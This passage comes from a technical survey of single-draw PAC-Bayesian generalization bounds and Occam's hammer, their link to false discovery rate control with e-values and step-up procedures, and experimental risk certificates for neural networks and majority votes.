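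With the power law at k = 8, F(q) = (9q)^(−8/9) for q up to 1/9 and zero beyond. Suppose the drawn classifier has density 1000 and makes 50 mistakes on 1000 examples. If its true error were 9.3%, Chernoff's bound would give a p-value of about 2.3 in a million. Dividing by δ = 0.05 gives about 46 in a million, where F is about 1000, matching the density. Larger true errors would make F exceed the density, so the upper limit is 9.3%, the same as in Blanchard and Fleuret's proposition.

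F also accounts for the positive part in that proposition. Without the positive part, the bound for k = 8 would use (9q)^(−8/9) beyond q = 1/9, where the area has already reached 1. Since p never exceeds 1, only values of q up to 1/δ matter, and the area up to that point is ((k + 1)/δ)^(1/(k+1)). The failure probability can therefore rise from 5% to at most 8.9% for k = 8 and 5.05% for k = 1000, whatever the posterior density.

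If Γ puts all its weight on one volume a, then F(q) is 1/a for q up to a and zero beyond, so the e-value is all or nothing. On a countable class with a = 1, this gives the union bound with a prior, including Langford's version with binomial tail inversion. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* shows that the generic averaged theorem, which requires a convex function of training and true error, cannot recover Langford's bound when the posterior is a single classifier. The single-draw proof has no convexity step, so it can use the all-or-nothing e-value.

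Parts of this argument are known in the literature on e-values for finite lists of tests. F is a calibrator in the sense of Vovk and Wang. In *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020), Wang and Ramdas show that suitable calibrators lead to the test thresholds that Blanchard and Roquain had derived from β. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) derives the calibrator when Γ weights each set size i in proportion to 1/i, and *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives one for any Γ on whole numbers. For K tests with a uniform prior, step 2 makes (K/δ) · F(Kp/δ) an e-value. It reaches K/(δ|A|), the threshold that Wang and Ramdas use for a returned set A, exactly when p is at most δβ(|A|)/K. Steps 3 and 4 extend this to posteriors with uneven densities on continuous classes.

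Accounts differ slightly on who first linked e-values to levels chosen after seeing the data. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025) names a lemma of Wang and Ramdas as the first explicit result, while *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) credits Katsevich and Ramdas with the link and Wang and Ramdas with its formal statement. The 2026 paper also cites Koning's converse result that every p-value that remains valid at such levels is the inverse of an e-value. Any repair of the linear level by a function of p alone would therefore have to use a calibrator.

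### Which theorem is more general

Viallard and colleagues describe the theorem of Rivasplata and colleagues as more general than Blanchard and Fleuret's, and the argument above confirms that it implies the hammer. If the prior is the complexity prior Π and e^f is F(p(h, S)/(δπ(h)))/π(h), then ξ is at most δ by step 2, and the theorem reduces to F(p(h, S)/(δπ(h))) < θ(h), which rules out the hammer's failure event. Classifiers with π(h) = 0 need no separate treatment, because the hammer evaluates their bounds at level zero, where no sample is bad.

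The implication also holds in the other direction if one uses the general level function δG(h, y) from the appendix of *Occam's hammer* rather than only the product form δπ(h)β(y). For any f and fixed prior, let E(h) = e^(f(h, S))/ξ, which has mean 1 over samples and prior together.

1. Call a sample bad for h at level α if E(h) is so large that a value at least as large has probability at most α. These events satisfy the hammer's conditions (at α = 0 one takes the empty set).
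2. Let G(h, y) be 1/δ times the probability that E(h) reaches 1/(δy). It never decreases in y, and the integral of G(h, y)/y² over y is the mean of E(h) over samples. Averaged over the prior this is 1, as the appendix requires.
3. At y = 1/θ(h), the level is the probability that E(h) reaches θ(h)/δ. Any sample on which E(h) does reach θ(h)/δ is therefore bad at that level, and by the hammer this happens with probability at most δ for the drawn classifier.

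The last statement is the theorem of Rivasplata and colleagues. The level function here depends on the unknown data distribution, which the hammer allows as long as the function does not depend on the sample. Blanchard and Fleuret also use a prior that nobody could compute when they apply the hammer to multiple testing.

Rivasplata and colleagues allow the prior to depend on the sample, but the two theorems are still equivalent if all these priors have densities relative to one fixed measure, as their Gibbs priors do. One can then multiply e^f by the prior's density and use the fixed measure as the prior. The density ratio changes by the same factor, so the bound is the same.

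For single-draw guarantees, the hammer and PAC-Bayesian bounds each subsume the other, although Blanchard and Fleuret wrote in the 2006 version of their paper that "Apparently one does not subsume the other" and hoped for further work on the relation. The two are still used differently. PAC-Bayesian bounds start from a function whose exponential mean has a known bound, while the hammer starts from error bounds with a confidence level, such as the binomial tail inversion.

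### What each route costs

Each of these bounds limits n · kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) to ln θ(h) + ln(1/δ) plus an extra term, so the table compares only the extra terms. It does so for the running example, with the Rényi bounds at α = 2.

| Single-draw bound (n = 1000, θ = 1000, 5% training error, δ = 0.05) | Extra cost | Bound on the true error |
|---|---|---|
| Hammer, Γ a point mass at the correct value | 0 | 8.7% |
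| Hammer, power law with k = 8 | 3.1 | 9.3% |
| Exponential moment of kl, constant 2√n | 4.1 | 9.5% |
| Hammer, power law with k = n | 6.9 | 10.0% |
| Rényi, Markov's inequality once | 7.1 | 10.1% |
| Rényi, as published | 12.2 | 10.9% |

The hammer's extra term, ln(k + 1) + ln θ(h)/k, grows with the density but not with n, whereas the exponential moment's term, ln(2√n), grows only with n.

With k = 8 and 1000 examples, the hammer loses its advantage when the density exceeds about 6 million. At a density of 1000, it loses it for samples of fewer than 114 examples. Guessing k correctly helps the hammer at high densities, but still leaves an extra term of about 1 + ln(1 + ln θ). This exceeds ln(2√n) once ln θ is above roughly 0.74√n − 1, which is about 22 for n = 1000. If the learner averages the power laws over k to avoid guessing, the extra term is 4.1 at a density of 1000, which cancels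 the hammer's advantage in the running example.

The 10.0% in the fourth row matters for reading comparisons in the literature, because Viallard and colleagues set k equal to the sample size when they compare the hammer with the other bounds. This makes the hammer's penalty 2.8 units larger than that of the exponential-moment bound. With k = 8 it would be 1.1 units smaller in the running example. For large networks, however, a small k would be a mistake. Some networks that Viallard and colleagues trained on images of handwritten digits have log densities of about 2400, with 30,000 examples left for the bound. For these, the penalty would be 302 units with k = 8, about 8.8 with the best k, and 5.8 with the exponential moment. After division by 30,000, the last two differ by only 0.0001, so the choice between the two routes hardly matters for such networks as long as k is not too small.

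The 4.1 can also be reduced. Using the exact mean of e^f instead of 2√n lowers it to 3.7 and the bound to 9.4%. Most of that mean comes from samples on which the training error is above the true error, which are irrelevant for an upper bound. Setting f to zero on these samples, as the hammer does, reduces the mean to about 8.5 for a classifier with a true error of 9%. Subtracting the logarithm of this mean from f, separately for each value of R(h), makes ξ equal to 1. Near a true error of 9%, the 4.1 then becomes ln(8.5) ≈ 2.1, and the bound is 9.1%, below the hammer's 9.3% with Chernoff's bound but above its 8.9% with the binomial tail inversion. An averaged bound could use this f only if it were still convex after the subtraction.

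## The same theorem as control of false discoveries

Statisticians who run many tests at once have the same problem as a learner who picks classifiers after seeing the data. In a microarray experiment, for example, they measure the activity of thousands of genes in a few tissue samples and look for genes that are unusually active. The null hypothesis for each gene is that its average activity does not exceed some fixed level. A test at level α rejects a true null hypothesis with probability at most α, and the p-value is the lowest level at which the test rejects. If 10,000 null hypotheses are all true, tests at level 5% can reject about 500 of them.

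Bonferroni's correction tests each of m hypotheses at level α/m. This is the union bound with a uniform prior, and it limits the probability of even one false rejection to α. In 1995 Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a more lenient target, the false discovery rate, which is the mean share of true null hypotheses among the rejected ones, with the share set to zero if nothing is rejected. Blanchard and Fleuret control it by applying Occam's hammer to tests.

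### From classifiers to null hypotheses

| Classifiers | Tests |
|---|---|
| Classifier h | Null hypothesis h |
| Set A that the learner returns | Set R of rejected hypotheses |
| Posterior | Uniform distribution on R |
| Inverse density 1/θ(h) | Number of rejections, \|R\| |
| Bad event B(h, α): the bound fails | The level-α test rejects h although h is true |
| Mean false prediction rate | False discovery rate |

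If h is false, rejecting it is correct, so its bad event is empty. The false discovery rate is therefore a single-draw quantity, the probability that a hypothesis drawn at random from the rejected ones is true.

The hammer assigns each hypothesis a level that depends on the size of R. A learner may return any set of classifiers and then evaluate their bounds at these levels. But an analyst has to use the levels to decide which hypotheses to reject, so the definition is circular, because R depends on levels that depend on its size.

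### The step-up procedure

Fix a prior Π over the m hypotheses and a distribution Γ over the possible numbers of rejections, 1 to m. The weighting function is β(k) = Σ iΓ(i), summed over i from 1 to k. Find the largest k for which at least k hypotheses satisfy

p_h ≤ αΠ(h)β(k),

and reject the hypotheses that satisfy it. There are exactly k of them, since with more the condition would also hold for k + 1. If no k works, reject nothing. With a uniform prior, this means sorting the p-values, comparing the k-th smallest with αβ(k)/m, and rejecting the k smallest for the largest k that passes. Statisticians call this a step-up procedure.

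Its false discovery rate is at most α, whatever the dependence between the tests:

1. Let Π(H₀) be the total prior weight of the true null hypotheses. As the hammer's complexity prior, use Π restricted to the true hypotheses and divided by Π(H₀). Nobody knows this prior, but only the proof uses it.
2. Set the hammer's δ to αΠ(H₀). Its level for a true hypothesis is then αΠ(h)β(|R|), the same as the procedure's cut-off.
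3. Every true hypothesis in R has a p-value below this level, so it counts as a failure. False hypotheses never do. The hammer's failure probability is therefore the false discovery rate, and it is at most αΠ(H₀).

With a uniform prior the limit is αm₀/m, where m₀ is the number of true null hypotheses.

When the prior is not uniform, the analyst divides each p-value by Π(h) before sorting. The 2007 paper multiplies instead, which must be a misprint. With ten hypotheses, a uniform prior and the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure described below, the printed rule would reject all ten hypotheses on any data, because at k = 10 it compares p/10, which is at most 0.1, with 0.17. Blanchard and Roquain give the correct version.

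### Ten p-values

As in the earlier example with 1000 classifiers, choosing Γ(i) proportional to 1/i makes the level grow in proportion to k, with β(k) = k/κ and κ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. This gives the cut-offs αk/(mκ), which Benjamini and Yekutieli found in 2001 by a proof specific to testing. The more popular Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses the cut-offs αk/m, which are κ times as large, or 2.93 times for ten tests.

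Suppose α = 5% and the table lists the seven smallest of ten p-values. The other three are 0.21, 0.48 and 0.74.

| k | k-th smallest p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off | Benjamini–Yekutieli cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0019 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.0045 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.0072 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
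| 5 | 0.0081 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.0150 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.0310 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.0120 |

Bonferroni rejects three hypotheses, Benjamini–Yekutieli five and Benjamini–Hochberg seven. Benjamini–Yekutieli rejects the fourth hypothesis even though its p-value is above its own cut-off, because the fifth p-value meets its cut-off.

The seven rejections of Benjamini–Hochberg have a weaker guarantee, which requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a certain sense. Blanchard and Fleuret doubt that microarrays meet this condition. Laboratories copy the genetic material many times before measuring it, and the strands compete for a limited supply of the copying enzyme. If a few strands use it up early, other genes look less active, which creates negative dependence. Practitioners still mostly use Benjamini–Hochberg.

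The procedure also works on classifiers. The null hypothesis for each classifier is that its true error is at least 10%, and the p-value comes from Chernoff's bound. With 1000 classifiers, 1000 examples and α = 5%, Bonferroni certifies that a classifier's error is below 10% only if it makes at most 60 mistakes. If at least 100 classifiers make 65 mistakes or fewer, Benjamini–Yekutieli certifies all of those, and on average at most 5% of the classifiers it certifies have a true error of 10% or more.

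### Self-consistency and dependency control

Blanchard and Roquain give two conditions that together imply control of the false discovery rate. Self-consistency, a condition on the algorithm alone, requires every rejected hypothesis h to satisfy p_h ≤ αΠ(h)β(|R|), where R is the set of rejected hypotheses. Dependency control requires E[1{p_h ≤ cβ(|R|)}/|R|] ≤ c for every true hypothesis h and every c > 0, which is the inequality from their lemma behind Occam's Hammer, applied to p_h and |R|. The false discovery rate is the sum of E[1{h ∈ R}/|R|] over true hypotheses h, and the two conditions bound each term by αΠ(h).

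The step-up procedure returns the largest self-consistent set, but smaller ones can be useful too. Blanchard and Roquain describe a medical image in which each pixel has its own hypothesis, and the user wants the rejected pixels to form a convex region or only a few connected pieces. If β comes from some Γ, the user can choose any self-consistent region, because the lemma then guarantees dependency control for every procedure.

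Without the correction (β(k) = k), the dependency condition holds only under further assumptions. The proof is short if the tests are independent and |R| never grows when a p-value rises. Hold the other p-values fixed and let u be the largest value of p_h that satisfies p_h ≤ c|R|. Whenever this inequality holds, p_h is at most u, so |R| is at least u/c. The inequality holds with probability at most u, so the mean of 1/|R|, counted as zero when the inequality fails, is at most u · c/u = c. Blanchard and Roquain extend the result to positively dependent tests, such as one-sided tests on jointly Gaussian statistics with no negative correlations.

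### Which numbers of rejections to favour

Bonferroni's cut-off corresponds to a Γ with all its weight on 1. It gives a stronger guarantee than the other choices of Γ, so another choice is worthwhile only if it rejects more hypotheses than Bonferroni's does. The table shows how many rejections each choice needs before its cut-off exceeds Bonferroni's.

| Γ(i) | β(k) | Rejections needed, m = 1000 | Order for large m | Rejections among the ten p-values |
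|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on 1 (Bonferroni) | 1 | – | – | 3 |
| Proportional to 1/i (Benjamini–Yekutieli) | k/κ | 8 | log m | 5 |
| Uniform | k(k + 1)/(2m) | 45 | √m | 1 |
| Proportional to i | k(k + 1)(2k + 1)/(3m(m + 1)) | 115 | m^(2/3) | 0 |

As a share of m, all three thresholds shrink to zero as m grows, so Bonferroni is best only when true effects are rare. The last two choices suit data with many effects. With 1000 tests, the uniform Γ has a higher cut-off than Benjamini–Yekutieli from 267 rejections on, and the Γ proportional to i overtakes the uniform one at 751.

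The exponential Γ that Blanchard and Roquain favour does well for intermediate numbers of rejections. With 1000 tests and a mean of 100, its cut-off is higher than Bonferroni's from 15 rejections and higher than Benjamini–Yekutieli's between 34 and 744. *A comprehensive error rate for multiple testing* (2011) gives another compromise, which keeps the weights 1/i only up to some number τ. With 1000 tests and τ = 100, this raises the Benjamini–Yekutieli cut-off by 44% for up to 100 rejections, and the cut-off stays higher until 144.

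None of these procedures ever rejects more hypotheses than Benjamini–Hochberg, since β(k) is at most k. On the ten p-values, a Γ with all its weight on 7 rejects seven, as Benjamini–Hochberg does, but a Γ with all its weight on 8 rejects none. Blanchard and Roquain admit that this disadvantage probably limits the practical value of their result, because they expect practitioners to keep using Benjamini–Hochberg even where nobody can check its assumptions.

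### Reshaping

Later papers call β a reshaping function and use it whenever the dependence between tests is unknown. *A unified treatment of multiple testing with prior knowledge using the p-filter* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2017) explains it as deliberately undercounting rejections. With ten tests, for instance, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure counts seven rejections as about 2.4. The paper's method controls the false discovery rate for several groupings of the same hypotheses at once, such as brain measurements grouped by region and by time, and it can apply a separate β to each grouping. *DAGGER* (Ramdas, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses β for hypotheses arranged in a graph, where the procedure may reject a hypothesis only after rejecting all its parents.

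Reshaping can greatly reduce power. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) uses it to keep the false discovery rate controlled when analysts later prune their discoveries, for example to remove redundant ones. The paper warns that the result might be very conservative and that it may be simpler to apply a correction like Bonferroni's and then prune in any way.

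Randomisation recovers some of the loss. *More powerful multiple testing under dependence via randomization* (2023) draws one number U uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the data, and replaces β(k) by β(k/U). The new cut-offs are never lower, and the guarantee remains the same. The proof uses the function F that turned p-values into e-values in the second proof of the hammer. A hypothesis passes its new cut-off exactly when U ≤ |R| · F(p_h/(αΠ(h))). For fixed data, |R| never grows as U rises, so the argument for independent tests applies with U in the role of the p-value. It limits the mean of 1/|R| over U to F(p_h/(αΠ(h))), whose mean over the data is at most αΠ(h) for a true hypothesis. On the ten p-values, the randomised Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure rejects a sixth hypothesis when U is at most 2/3, so two analysts with the same data may report different discoveries.

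### Procedures based on e-values

No correction is needed if each hypothesis has an e-value, which has mean at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. The e-BH procedure in Wang and Ramdas's *False discovery rate control with e-values* finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(αk), and rejects the hypotheses with the k largest e-values. For ten tests at 5%, one rejection requires an e-value of at least 200, while five rejections require e-values of at least 40 each. As with error bounds that come from e-values, the number of rejections cancels in the proof, so the false discovery rate is at most αm₀/m under any dependence.

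Wang and Ramdas tested the procedure on 496 cryptocurrencies listed in January 2015. The null hypothesis for each coin was that its price was not expected to grow in any month, given the market's past. Their e-value was the wealth in June 2021 of someone who started with one dollar and rebalanced monthly to keep half their wealth in the coin. Their p-value was 1 divided by the highest wealth reached along the way. At 5%, e-BH selected 42 coins and Benjamini–Yekutieli 15. When the investor instead put everything into the coin and held it, e-BH selected 3 and Benjamini–Yekutieli 11. The first strategy ended with more wealth for most coins.

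In simulations with 500 hypotheses, about a quarter of them false, e-BH made 73.2 correct discoveries on average. Benjamini–Yekutieli made 70.4, and Benjamini–Hochberg, which had no guarantee in that setting, made 75.3. Of the e-BH discoveries, 1.6% were false, well below the permitted 5%. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) identifies this conservatism as the main obstacle to wider use of e-BH.

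Part of the slack comes from the factor m₀/m, which makes the guarantee stricter than necessary when many null hypotheses are false. Blanchard and Roquain tried to reduce this slack by estimating the weight of the true null hypotheses in a first stage. If the two stages share α equally, this helps only when the first stage rejects more than half of the hypotheses.

*Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* uses the slack without an estimate. For every set S of hypotheses, the analyst computes an e-value E(S) for the claim that all members of S are true. The analyst may reject a set R if, for every S, the share of R that belongs to S is at most αE(S). One such S is the set of true hypotheses, so the share of false discoveries in R is at most α times that set's e-value. Since an e-value has mean at most 1 when its claim is true, the expected share is at most α. The bound holds for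 all permitted sets R at once, so the analyst can choose among them after seeing the data. The paper also proves that every procedure that controls the false discovery rate has this form.

The closed version of Benjamini–Yekutieli computes E(S) by converting the p-values in S to e-values and averaging them. The conversion uses the harmonic sum for the size of S instead of the one for all m tests, so smaller sets need a smaller correction. On the ten p-values it rejects six hypotheses instead of five. On a breast cancer data set with 4919 hypotheses, it raises the number of discoveries at 5% from 614 to 677.

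The closed procedure never rejects fewer hypotheses than the original. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Bringing closure to FDR control*, conclude that Benjamini–Yekutieli is inadmissible, meaning that another procedure with the same guarantee never rejects fewer hypotheses and sometimes rejects more. The same approach improves the step-up procedure for any other Γ. Benjamini–Hochberg was harder to improve, but Goeman (2026) improves it for positively dependent tests in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*.

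## What single-draw bounds have certified in experiments

For large trained models, the log density can run into the thousands, so it matters much more than the constants compared so far. The bounds certified in experiments therefore depend mainly on how researchers choose the prior and train the posterior.

Blanchard and Fleuret announced simulations of Occam's hammer, but these do not seem to have appeared. The nearest substitute is the work of Viallard and colleagues, who wrote that nobody had used single-draw bounds in practice before them. They trained networks with several such bounds, including Blanchard and Fleuret's. For the latter, they used the version with Chernoff's bound and k = n. Blanchard and Fleuret expected the version with the exact binomial to do better, but it still seems not to have been tested this way.

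### The recipe

A smooth prior centred on random weights is useless for a large network, because training moves the weights very far from it. Viallard and colleagues therefore learn the prior from part of the data:

1. Split the training examples into two halves.
2. Train a network on the first half, adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the weights at every step. Save the weights after each epoch (one pass through the data). Each saved set of weights is the centre of one candidate prior, a Gaussian with variance σ².
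3. Choose the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the second half. With T candidates, a union bound covers this choice and adds ln T to the numerator of the bound.
4. Start a posterior at the chosen prior and move its centre by minimising the bound itself on the second half. A smooth loss between 0 and 1 replaces the error rate during this training.
5. Draw one network from the posterior, count its mistakes on the second half and compute the bound. This number is the network's certificate.

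The learner has to keep the first network it draws, as redrawing would invalidate the certificate.

Viallard and colleagues tested the recipe on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), using convolutional networks with far more weights than training examples. In each setting they drew 400 networks from the posterior and reported averages, so the figures describe a typical draw.

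### Why the log density is hard to minimise

They compared their own bound, which contains the Rényi divergence between posterior and prior, with three bounds that contain ln θ(h) for the drawn network. Each bound served both as the training objective and as the certificate. The Rényi bound was tightest on average in 20 of 24 settings, and at the larger of two learning rates the difference was huge:

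| Data set and noise variance σ² | Rivasplata and colleagues | Blanchard and Fleuret | Catoni | Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10⁻⁵ | 25.4% | 25.5% | 30.4% | 1.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10⁻⁴ | 24.6% | 24.7% | 25.6% | 9.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10⁻⁶ | 99.4% | 96.9% | 83.1% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 10⁻⁵ | 68.8% | 68.9% | 67.9% | 30.2% |

The networks were fairly similar. On CIFAR-10 at σ² = 10⁻⁵, those trained with density-ratio bounds had a test error of about 29% and a certified error bound of 68% or more.

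The noise in the training objective explains the gap. As in the earlier Gaussian example, the gradient of ln θ contains the term ε/σ², where ε is the random displacement of the weights. The printed divergences give a rough check of how much this matters. On MNIST, the average log density was about 720, 2400, 7600 and 24,000 as σ² fell from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ in tenfold steps, growing by a factor of roughly √10 ≈ 3.2 each time.

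Noise alone would produce this pattern. The optimiser, Adam, divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size. If ε/σ² dominates the gradient, every weight takes random steps of about the learning rate η, while a pull proportional to (w − v)/σ draws it back towards the prior's centre v. The two effects balance when w − v has variance ησ/2, which gives a network with d weights a KL divergence of dη/(4σ). With η = 10⁻⁴, this formula fits all four values if the network has between 900,000 and 1 million weights. If so, the certificates mostly reflect how far the noise pushed the weights.

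On CIFAR-10 at σ² = 10⁻⁵, the Rényi divergence, which does not have this noise, stayed at 3.1, while the log densities under the other objectives reached about 7000 to 8700.

The experiment therefore shows that ln θ is a poor training objective, but not that it is a poor certificate. At the smaller learning rate the log densities stayed low, and on MNIST with σ² = 10⁻⁴ the bounds of Rivasplata and colleagues and the Rényi bound gave 1.31%. Blanchard and Fleuret's bound gave 1.36% with k = n, but would have given just under 1.3% with k = 8, because the log density was only about 7.

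### What the learned prior contributes

In that setting, the Rényi divergence between the posterior trained on it and its prior was 0.0007. Step 4 of the recipe hardly changed the weights, so the drawn network was practically the one trained on the first half of the data. It made mistakes on 0.92% of the second half and 0.77% of the official test set.

The larger learning rate let the posterior move farther from the prior. On MNIST with σ² = 10⁻⁵, the divergence was about 2.2 instead of 0.008, and the certificate was 1.08% instead of 1.48%. Training the posterior can thus improve the certificate, but even then the posterior stays very close to a prior that already classifies well.

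If the posterior equals the prior, the second half of the data is a held-out test set. One can then apply Chernoff's bound for a single fixed classifier directly. Viallard and colleagues do not print this comparison, but their numbers are enough to compute it, taking ten epochs, which fits the printed bounds, and δ = 0.05:

| Guarantee for the MNIST network with 0.92% mistakes on 30,000 examples | Bound |
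|---|---|
| Held-out test, network fixed in advance | 1.06% |
| Held-out test, best of ten epochs | 1.11% |
| Single-draw bound with density ratio 1 and ten priors | 1.21% |
| Rényi bound, as published | 1.31% |
| Averaged bound for the randomised network, as published | 3.63% |

Both single-draw bounds are slightly worse than the plain test because part of each numerator allows the learner to move the posterior, which it hardly did here.

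The averaged bound is worst because it depends on the mean training error of a randomised network, which nobody can compute exactly. Viallard and colleagues estimated this mean from 400 draws and bounded the estimation error. That step is unrelated to PAC-Bayesian theory, and it alone raises 0.92% to about 3.1%, though more draws would reduce the loss. A single-draw bound avoids the step because it needs the training error of only one network.

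A held-out test can also give a small bound. On the official MNIST test set of 10,000 examples, 77 mistakes give a Chernoff bound of 1.0%, with all 60,000 training examples left for training. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) states that the best PAC-Bayesian bounds for networks are significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split. It leaves out learned priors because, on tasks such as CIFAR-10, the method then becomes equivalent to a train/test split with PAC-Bayesian machinery added. The MNIST figures support this view.

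### Certificates without a learned prior

A data-independent prior is a harder test, since all of the data then go into both training and the bound. Viallard, Emonet and colleagues (2024) try this with Gibbs posteriors in *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures*. The posterior's density is proportional to exp(−μ(h, S)), where μ can be any function the user chooses, such as a multiple of the training loss or a norm of the weights.

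The density ratio then contains a normalising constant Z, the integral of exp(−μ) over all classifiers, which nobody can compute for a network. They get around it by drawing a second classifier h′ from the prior. If π is the prior's density, exp(−μ(h′, S))/π(h′) has mean Z, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 2Z/δ with probability at most δ/2. This gives an upper limit on −ln Z that uses only h′. With a uniform prior on a bounded set of weights, the single-draw bound becomes

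kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) ≤ ( μ(h′, S) − μ(h, S) + ln(8√n/δ²) ) / n.

Every term on the right can be computed, but h′ is an untrained network. Suppose μ is α times the smooth loss used in the experiments. An untrained network that gives each of ten classes probability 0.1 has a loss of about 0.54. If the drawn network has a loss near zero and α = n, the limit on the divergence is about 0.54, and the bound is 42% even if it makes no mistakes. A small α lowers the bound, but then the posterior hardly favours good networks.

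The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a small network with four convolutional layers and about 7800 weights. Posterior samples came from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each gradient step. As expected, the bounds with the uniform prior grew with α. When half of the data was reserved for learning a prior of the same Gibbs form, the bound stayed low at high α because both h and h′ were trained networks.

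They also tried adding norms of the weights to μ, such as the distance from the initial weights. When μ measured only the norm, the bounds all equaled 1. Norms are poor predictors here partly because rescaling the weights of such a network changes the norm but not the predictions.

The most striking result used a neural network as the function μ, trained to predict the gap between training and test error from a classifier's weights. The resulting bounds were tight without a learned prior, but they may not apply to the classifiers tested. An untrained network also has almost no gap, since it is wrong on about 90% of both training and new images. A posterior that rewards only small gaps therefore gives trained networks little advantage, and untrained ones fill far more of the weight space. The sampler started from an already trained network and ran for ten epochs, so its output was probably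 not a genuine draw from the posterior, which the theorem requires.

Maurer and colleagues face the same sampling problem with the Gibbs posterior for the training loss. Their formula for the log density requires the mean training error at every temperature, so they run SGLD at a series of inverse temperatures from 0 to 64,000 and add up the results. In networks large enough to fit random labels, the training error at low inverse temperatures distinguishes true labels from random ones. On MNIST with true labels, split into digits 0–4 and 5–9, the training error falls from 50% to 17% at an inverse temperature of 500 and to 10% at 1000. With random labels it falls much more slowly.

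The theory cannot control the sampler's error at realistic step sizes, so the experiments use random labels to calibrate the bounds. With two classes and random labels, every classifier has a true error of 50%. The calibration factor is the smallest number that, multiplied by the estimated divergence for random labels, still gives a bound of at least 50%. The estimated divergence for the true labels is then multiplied by the same factor. In an experiment with 8000 examples, the factor was 0.77 for MNIST and 0.89 for CIFAR-10, so calibration tightened the bounds. If the bound for random labels is loose, the true divergence may be larger than the calibrated one. The calibrated bounds are therefore upper estimates that held in every reported experiment, but they are not guaranteed to hold.

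On MNIST with all ten digits, the main comparison is of the mean error over the posterior. It compares these estimates with results for networks that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained by minimising PAC-Bayesian bounds. Both used a prior that did not depend on the data. The last column gives Chernoff's bound for the test error on 10,000 held-out examples.

| Network and method | Test error | Bound | Held-out bound |
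|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Maurer and colleagues | 3.4% | 24.7% | 3.8% |
| Fully connected, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, lowest bound | 9.2% | 31.6% | 9.9% |
| Convolutional, Maurer and colleagues | 1.8% | 20.3% | 2.2% |
| Convolutional, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, lowest bound | 5.1% | 21.7% | 5.7% |

The best single-draw bound on MNIST error is about 20% without a learned prior and between 1% and 2% with one. The architectures differ, but the learned prior clearly accounts for most of the tightness.

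### One weighted majority vote

Julien Bastian and colleagues, in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (September 2026), apply single-draw bounds to a much smaller classifier, a weighted majority vote over a fixed list of simple voters. The prior and posterior are Dirichlet distributions over the vector of weights, so one draw from the posterior fixes the weights and gives a deterministic vote. Zantedeschi and colleagues had earlier bounded the mean error of the vote over random draws of the weights.

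The experiments used nine data sets with two classes and six with more. For two classes, the voters were decision rules that each compared one input feature with a threshold, with ten thresholds per feature, all fixed before seeing the data. Training minimised the bound on 80% of the data, leaving 20% for testing, and each experiment was repeated ten times. In the table below, the held-out column again applies Chernoff's bound to the mean test error.

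| Data set (training examples) | Test error, density ratio | Single vote, density ratio | Single vote, Rényi | Mean error of a random vote | Best older method | Held-out bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman (245) | 26.8% | 51.5% | 54.8% | 42.2% | 75.7% | 42% |
| Splice (2552) | 10.1% | 29.3% | 31.7% | 32.1% | 46.4% | 13.3% |
| Mushrooms (6499) | 1.9% | 6.0% | 6.6% | 4.7% | 11.4% | 2.9% |
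| Adult (26,049) | 24.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% | 24.8% | 41.0% | 25.4% |
| MNIST (56,000) | 14.8% | 16.0% | 16.6% | 15.9% | 30.8% | 15.5% |

The older methods bound the vote's error indirectly, for example by twice the mean error of a randomly drawn voter. The single-draw bounds are far tighter on all 15 data sets. On MNIST, the bound for one fixed vote is 0.1 percentage points higher than the bound for a random vote, but on Haberman, the smallest data set, it is nine points higher.

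Here the density ratio gives tighter certificates than the Rényi divergence on every data set, the opposite of the result for networks. One reason is that the confidence term is 4 ln(2/δ) ≈ 14.8 in the Rényi bound, with the chosen order of 1.5, but only ln(1/δ) ≈ 3.0 in the density-ratio bound. With 245 examples, that difference of 11.8 is large. There are also far fewer weights than in a neural network, so less noise enters the log density. The noise still caused some trouble, as training with the density ratio was the slowest method on three data sets. The Rényi objective was always faster than both methods for random votes. On Adult, it took 438 seconds, against 1795 for the exact random-vote method.

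A tight certificate does not make a classifier useful. The task in the Adult dataset is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and about 24% do. The certified votes had a test error of 24.07% in all ten runs, exactly the error of always answering "no". An older method had a test error of 16.2%, but its bound was 41.0%. Minimising the bound favoured a vote that was easy to certify over one that was accurate.

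For the data sets with more than two classes, the voters were decision trees, which have to be learned. A random forest was grown on each half of the training data, and the other half was used to choose and certify the weights of its trees. This gives two votes, and the certificate bounds the average of their errors. The 16.0% for MNIST therefore guarantees only that each vote alone has an error of at most 32%.

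### Certificates for a classifier that nobody drew

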